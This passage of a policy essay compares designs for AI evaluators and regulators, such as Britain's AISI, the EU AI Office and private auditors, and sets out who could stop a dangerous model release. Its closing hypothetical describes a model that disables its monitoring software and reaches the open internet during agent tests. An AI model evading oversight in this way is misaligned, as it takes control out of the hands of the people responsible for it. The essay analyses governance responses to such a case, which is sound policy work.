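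Researchers could start by regrading the frameworks against Stelling and colleagues' 65 criteria, scoring the legal documents separately from the voluntary ones. If the legal documents became vaguer while the voluntary ones did not, liability would be a likely cause. Developers with revenue below $500 million could serve as a rough comparison group, because SB 53 does not require them to publish a framework. They are smaller and have fewer safety staff, so researchers would need to compare how each group's scores changed over time rather than the scores themselves.

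Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, say California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to handle incident reports. Those choices will affect whether the results can be measured. If the state widens its definition of an incident in 2027, reports will rise even if companies are no more candid, so officials should record how many reports would have met the old definition.

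Hosting platforms and other targets could independently count some incidents using their own security logs. For example, if those logs showed 40 intrusions by AI agents in 2026 and 40 in 2028, and developers had disclosed 12 of the 2026 intrusions and 24 of the 2028 ones, the share disclosed would have risen from 30% to 60%. This count would miss incidents that never leave a developer's network. Starting in 2028, the Illinois audits might uncover some of those, if auditors can read the internal logs and publish how many incidents they found.

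## The competing proposals for how evaluators and regulators should relate

Nobody will have run that before-and-after comparison by the time legislators have to decide who tests AI models and who enforces the rules. The evaluator could stay out of regulation permanently, become the regulator, supply a separate regulator with evidence, or be a private firm that a public body supervises. The debate has been particularly active in Britain, which has a respected evaluator but no frontier AI regulator, and so could still adopt any of these designs.

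### A technical evaluator that never regulates

In September 2024, British ministers were drafting a bill to make companies' voluntary safety promises binding and to turn AISI into a body at arm's length from the government. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with academics from Oxford and Cambridge, called both ideas steps in the right direction but argued that AISI should never become a regulator. Its contributors included staff of Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, who did not necessarily endorse the paper.

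The paper argues that companies work with AISI because they respect its technical judgement, much as they respect that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and that regulatory powers would undermine this trust. Under its proposal, AISI would develop better tests, promote international standards and help others to assess companies, and Parliament would protect AISI's independence by law. The paper suggests the National Data Guardian as a model. The Guardian is legally independent of the health department and issues guidance on data, while the Information Commissioner's Office has the enforcement powers. The paper also warns that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was less effective because the government never gave it the independence it had planned.

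Keegan McBride, who co-wrote the paper, had already made the same case about NIST in a 2024 commentary, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity*. McBride feared that new AI bills and executive orders would draw the agency into politically charged decisions and make it lose its reputation for neutrality. Companies can ignore most NIST standards, so the agency's influence depends on that reputation. If failing a NIST test could lead to a fine, companies would have a reason to send lawyers to the meetings where NIST scientists design the test.

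But the joint paper would let enforcers use AISI's findings. AISI itself would "monitor and publicly report compliance but not enforce it". It would share information with existing regulators, partly to help them act against developers that broke their safety commitments. Until Parliament decided who should enforce the rules on frontier AI, ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence, with safeguards against political misuse.

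A company that would hide a fault from a regulator would also hide it from an evaluator that reports to one, so the design encourages candour much less than its emphasis on trust suggests. The Tony Blair Institute claims that regulatory powers would undermine trust in AISI, but it cites only McBride's commentary, which is an argument rather than a study of how companies behaved.

Supporters have two good replies. First, keeping AISI out of enforcement protects the quality of its science, whatever its effect on disclosure. A tester who also has to win a case against the company may be tempted to run the experiment most likely to produce a violation, or to play down doubts about the result. Second, under the paper's proposal, AISI could share information only for "clearly defined purposes". Parliament could make this a use limit by defining those purposes narrowly, for example by allowing AISI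 to warn a health regulator about a dangerous product but not to supply evidence for a fine.

The paper also said that fines have limited impact on companies' behaviour and that Britain could hardly block a model's release worldwide, although it still called for a bill to include enforcement powers. It mentioned less familiar penalties, such as barring a company from government contracts or from UK Biobank, a large store of health data. If fines have little effect on companies, they should do little to discourage sharing either, unless a small fine changes how staff see their duty, as it may have done for parents at the Haifa day-care centres.

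The Tony Blair Institute based its proposal partly on its 2024 judgement that frontier models posed limited cyber, biological and national-security risks, which did not yet justify restrictive rules. After the attack on Hugging Face, that judgement is hard to defend for cyber security. This strengthens the case for having a regulator soon, but does not affect whether AISI should be that regulator.

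### One body that tests and enforces

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, wants AISI to enforce rules as well as test models. Its supporters think the main danger is that companies will build systems nobody can control, and that an institute limited to giving advice cannot prevent this. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), ControlAI proposed requiring companies to get a licence before training models above a certain size.

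Under a system of fines, a company that says nothing may never be caught. A licensing system bars the company from releasing its product until it has satisfied the regulator, so it can no longer gain by refusing to deal with the evaluator at all. It could still leave its worst results out of the application.

The other advantage of a single body is that information doesn't get lost between two organisations. In Foarta and Sugaya's model of banking, an authority with the power to step in may fail to act because a separate supervisor holds the information about warning signs. Technical specialists are also scarce. Narayan told Parliament that AISI has more than 100 of them, and a second body that needed to understand their findings would have to recruit from the same small group.

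The EU AI Office is the closest to a working example. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous model. The Office can then open what the AI Act calls a structured dialogue with the company before demanding access or ordering any change. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the company has made, including those in the code of practice. A single body can therefore start with persuasion and reward cooperation, much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

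How well this works is still unknown, because the Commission's power to fine these companies is new and most of its dealings with them are confidential. Critics of a combined body expect companies to answer its questions and volunteer nothing else. Defenders usually reply that a legal right of access makes the companies' goodwill unnecessary. That is persuasive for models, logs and test results, but much less so for early doubts that nobody has written down.

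A combined body also judges its own work. If its testers report that a model is dangerous and the company says the test was faulty, the official who decides between them works for the same body as the testers. Congress separated accident investigators from the rest of the transport department partly because officials find it hard to criticise their own organisation. Courts can correct some mistakes. For example, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the Commission's fines. But a case may take years, and a model may be obsolete within months.

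Britain would have an additional difficulty, because the companies it most wants to test are American. The Tony Blair Institute warned that if one country demanded very deep access, other governments might follow its example, which would put the companies' secrets at risk. It added that slowing a release only in Britain does little for safety. The EU can deny companies access to a much larger market, so what works for the AI Office might not work for an AISI with the same powers.

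### A separate regulator that uses the evaluator's work

In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work "invaluable" and said the voluntary cooperation behind it needed protecting. But it listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements that voluntary cooperation cannot fill. These include no legal power to access models, no compulsory incident reporting, no independent checks on companies' safety claims and no power to halt deployment.

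The committee held that the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide how much risk society should accept, and that scientific institutions should inform those decisions. This is the best argument for having two bodies, and it does not depend on how companies react to penalties. AISI can establish that a model finds serious flaws in banking software. Deciding whether the public should tolerate that ability, which also helps banks repair their systems, requires a value judgment. Scientists have no special authority to make that judgment, and their research may suffer if they have to defend it in public.

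In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Such a body could rely on AISI for technical evidence and also cover matters AISI does not test, such as how an employer uses a model to choose staff.

The business committee also suggested a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside rules aimed at known risks. This duty would discourage minimal compliance because it would still apply after a company had run every test on an official list. But it would be vague, so a company may not know when it has done enough, and a regulator may not be able to prove that it did too little.

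Companies could object that this arrangement has AISI find violations for the regulator. One solution is to limit what AISI must pass on. Suppose it finds 20 weaknesses in a model, and the company fixes 18 within a month, disputes one and ignores one. AISI could keep the 18 confidential and refer the other two to the regulator. The company would then lose little by cooperating and would have a good reason to fix weaknesses quickly. But this would give AISI the power to decide which companies to refer, so it could no longer describe itself as a purely technical body.

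A regulator that depends on AISI must be able to judge what AISI tells it. According to the Tony Blair Institute, in 2024 the government had set aside £10 million to improve existing regulators' AI skills and £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade. With that split, a regulator would probably have to accept AISI's findings without checking them, and the second opinion that two bodies are supposed to provide would be worth little.

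The committee acknowledged that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's legal reach. It was particularly worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once a developer publishes the weights, no regulator can recall them, so a power to block the release is useful only if officials see the model beforehand.

### Private evaluators under public supervision

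Other proposals would leave most testing to private organisations that the industry pays and a public body supervises. The Council on Foreign Relations and the Federation of American Scientists both published such plans in 2026. The most detailed is *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues. Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI.

Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders check company accounts and food supply chains more rigorously than AI. They want auditors to verify what an AI company says about its safety and security, using information that the company could not reasonably publish. They define four levels of assurance to show how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels range from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous checks using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

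Private auditing is attractive partly because private evaluators can pay more than a government department, work in several countries and expand quickly. A company may also be more willing to show its trade secrets to an auditor bound by contract than to a government that could pass them to its intelligence services. The Tony Blair Institute agreed that AISI should not carry out every evaluation itself and hoped for a market in AI assurance, with AISI setting the standards. Private auditing can therefore be combined with any of the public designs.

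The weakness of this approach is that an auditor who depends on a company for fees or future access has a reason to be lenient, as the factory auditors in Gujarat did. The Federation of American Scientists proposes an independent clearinghouse for evaluations.

In a hypothetical version, five AI companies each pay €20 million a year into a fund. A public supervisor assigns evaluators by lot, pays them from the fund and repeats a fifth of their tests. No company can then punish an unwelcome finding by hiring a different evaluator. But the lottery needs enough eligible evaluators. If only four organisations can do the work and three are ineligible because they recently held contracts with the company being evaluated, only one is left to assign.

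Public bodies have conflicts of interest too. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of Parliament's science committee, Chi Onwurah, objected that Matt Clifford had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which gives public money to AI research. The agency is not an evaluator, but AI companies want to hire people who understand frontier AI well enough to oversee it, whether they work for a ministry or an audit firm.

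*Frontier AI Auditing* also includes a safe harbour, whose effects would depend heavily on its conditions. If the law reduces penalties for companies that pass an audit, companies will look for auditors who pass everyone. If it instead rewards companies that open their records, accept an auditor they did not choose and fix what the auditor finds, a bad result carries a smaller penalty and companies have less reason to hide it. The EPA's Audit Policy worked roughly this way, though companies mostly used it to disclose minor paperwork violations. A safe harbour is also useful only where there are penalties to reduce, so it would do little in Britain under current law.

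### The British government's position in late 2026

The British government has kept AISI a non-regulator while seeking limited new powers. In April, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told an MP who had asked about compulsory independent assessments that regulators should oversee the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and that AISI's role was to gather evidence for government decisions. On this view, the health regulator oversees a medical chatbot, the financial regulator oversees a trading program, and nobody needs to license the underlying model.

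That position came under pressure after the Hugging Face attack. Onwurah asked ministers in September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan, now attending Cabinet, replied to calls for legislation at a party conference event by saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the power and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

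John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners but is not banned from doing so. In any case, the argument applies only to models built in Britain, so it doesn't cover a model trained in California and used by a British hospital.

On 12 October Narayan took a different tone in Parliament, saying that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks. Keeping AISI's access to unreleased models had taken weeks of talks with the companies and the US government, including a gathering hosted by the King in Scotland and meetings at the United Nations. Supporters of voluntary access can point out that the talks succeeded, while opponents can reply that a tester with a secure right of access wouldn't need such talks.

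Narayan also said that the government was considering how organisations could identify and report near misses involving AI. A week later, the government tabled its amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper reported that the package would also allow information to be shared abroad only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. That restriction may reassure companies that worry about where their secrets might go, but it would not prevent a British authority from using the information against them.

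Smith explains how an amendment to a cyber-security bill could apply to a foreign AI developer. If a power company or data centre uses a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, and politicians could then sanction it for refusing tests. This is close to the interim arrangement the Tony Blair Institute suggested in 2024, in which ministers would impose penalties and AISI would supply the evidence. Smith complains that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving little time for scrutiny. The power's scope would depend largely on secondary legislation, which could limit it to investigating incidents or extend it to testing before release.

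On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read out parts of the letter to MPs the next day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces passages in which AISI warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", while stressing that this was highly uncertain. The letter shows that an evaluator without legal powers can still have influence, since its warning reached the head of government and quickly became public. But AISI had to rely on Burnham to act on the warning.

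Burnham responded with four principles to begin an international conversation: human control at every level, rapid reporting of incidents, independent verification, and an effort to keep powerful models in the hands of people who will use them well. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presented human control as the core principle on which nations should agree. On verification, Burnham spoke of independent experts who might be embedded in the companies. These experts could be AISI staff or private evaluators, so the principle is compatible with every design in this debate. Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked whether companies would accept such principles, given that Anthropic had just redacted much of METR's evidence. Burnham answered that he had been talking to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought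 intervention was needed.

### Where the proposals really disagree

Nearly everyone in this debate wants skilled, independent testers, and most accept that someone should eventually have the power to enforce rules. Their disagreements are narrower than they appear from the arguments over AISI's status.

| Design | Can officials compel access? | Do findings reach the enforcer? | Who could stop a release? |
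|---|---|---|---|
| AISI as a technical body (Tony Blair Institute) | Left to later rules, with a warning against demanding too much | Yes, for defined purposes | A regulator or minister, if Parliament agrees |
| One body (EU AI Office) | Yes | Yes, automatically | The Commission |
| Separate regulator, informed by AISI | Yes, if Parliament fills the gaps the committee listed | Yes, in full or by referral | The regulator |
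| Supervised private auditors | Through contracts, or a legal duty to undergo audits | Depends on the supervisor's rules | The company, unless the supervisor has the power |

People disagree about compulsory access partly because they fear different things. Opponents expect companies to hand over the minimum and stop explaining what it means. Supporters have seen AISI lose access for reasons unrelated to its conduct. Compulsory and voluntary access could coexist if a law guaranteed access to the model and its test records and left companies free to give more help. The risk is that companies would then give only the guaranteed minimum, which the experiments on workers and employers suggest the most generous ones might do.

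Every public design passes at least some findings to the enforcer, even the one its supporters defend on grounds of trust. The strictest protections in other industries, such as NASA's removal of pilots' names, work because a reader can learn from an incident without knowing who was involved. But a finding about an AI model is useful mainly to people who know which model it is. The realistic options for AI are therefore to pass on all findings, to pass on only serious or unrepaired faults, or to pass on all findings with a legal bar on using them for fines.

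How evaluators are paid deserves more attention than it gets. A publicly funded evaluator can offend a company without losing income, but it may have to compete with hospitals for its budget. A private evaluator doesn't compete for public money, but it may lose business if it offends the companies that pay it. The Tony Blair Institute noted that companies in many regulated industries contribute to the cost of testing, and it saw a strong case for exploring this in AI. A compulsory levy would fund either kind of evaluator without giving any company power over its tester.

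The power to stop a release has the largest consequences for the company, because a month's delay to a leading model could easily cost more than any fine now available in California. That power may therefore discourage voluntary sharing more than fines do, and a limit on the use of shared information would not solve this problem if it barred only fines.

### One dangerous result under each design

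In a hypothetical case, an evaluator runs a new model 200 times as an agent in a closed test network on 10 February. In three of those runs, the model switches off the software that monitors it and reaches the open internet. The company plans to release the model on 1 March, and its engineers already use it for 10,000 similar jobs a week. At the same rate, it would escape monitoring about 150 times a week. The company replies that the testers built their network badly. Fixing the model properly would take six weeks and cost €120 million in lost sales.

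Under any of the designs, the evaluator would tell the company immediately, and a responsible company might voluntarily delay the release. The choice of design matters if the company refuses to delay.

If AISI is a purely technical body, it can warn ministers and regulators and tell the public that the company is breaking its safety commitments. The bad publicity might persuade the company to delay the release. If it doesn't, the company releases the model on 1 March, and a minister with interim powers might fine it later. A €10 million fine would not change the company's decision, because waiting costs twelve times as much.

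A combined body with licensing power could withhold the licence until the company repaired the model or proved the test wrong. This is the fastest way to stop a dangerous release, but also the most expensive if the decision is mistaken, since a faulty test network would cost the company €120 million. The EU AI Office could act quickly if it already knew about the result. But under the code of practice it might receive the company's safety report only on release day, and it would need grounds to begin its own evaluation. It might therefore restrict the model only after the public had started using it.

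If the regulator is separate, AISI has to pass its result on, which delays the decision. Suppose AISI takes a week to prepare its referral and the regulator takes two weeks to hear both sides. The regulator would then decide on 3 March, two days after the release, which would be too late if the company had published the model's weights. A law could prevent this by automatically suspending a release, for perhaps 30 days, once AISI had referred a serious finding. That would give the regulator time to get a second opinion, and a mistake by AISI would cost the company about a month's sales.

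A private auditor could refuse to certify the model, and the company might lose its safe harbour as a result. If that raised the company's expected damages and penalties by €50 million, releasing the model would still cost less than waiting. The increase would have to exceed €120 million to make waiting cheaper. Others might not learn of the auditor's finding unless the supervisor required auditors to report directly to it.

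Stopping the release would not stop the 10,000 jobs a week inside the company. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak controls on internal use as one of the ten gaps it identified, and most of the powers in these proposals apply to models that a company is about to sell. An evaluator embedded in the company is the most likely to notice what is happening on its internal systems, but would need to be able to report it to someone with legal powers.

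All of this assumes that the evaluator had the model. Suppose that in January the company thought there was a 10% chance of a finding that would delay its release by six weeks. If an evaluator's findings could stop the release, submitting the model would have an expected cost of €12 million. If outside testing was worth only €5 million to the company, and nobody could compel it to submit the model, it would not do so. It would submit the model voluntarily if the findings could not delay the release. A government that wants the power to stop dangerous releases therefore also needs a legal right of access to models, because companies would be less likely to volunteer for a test the more they expected to lose from it.
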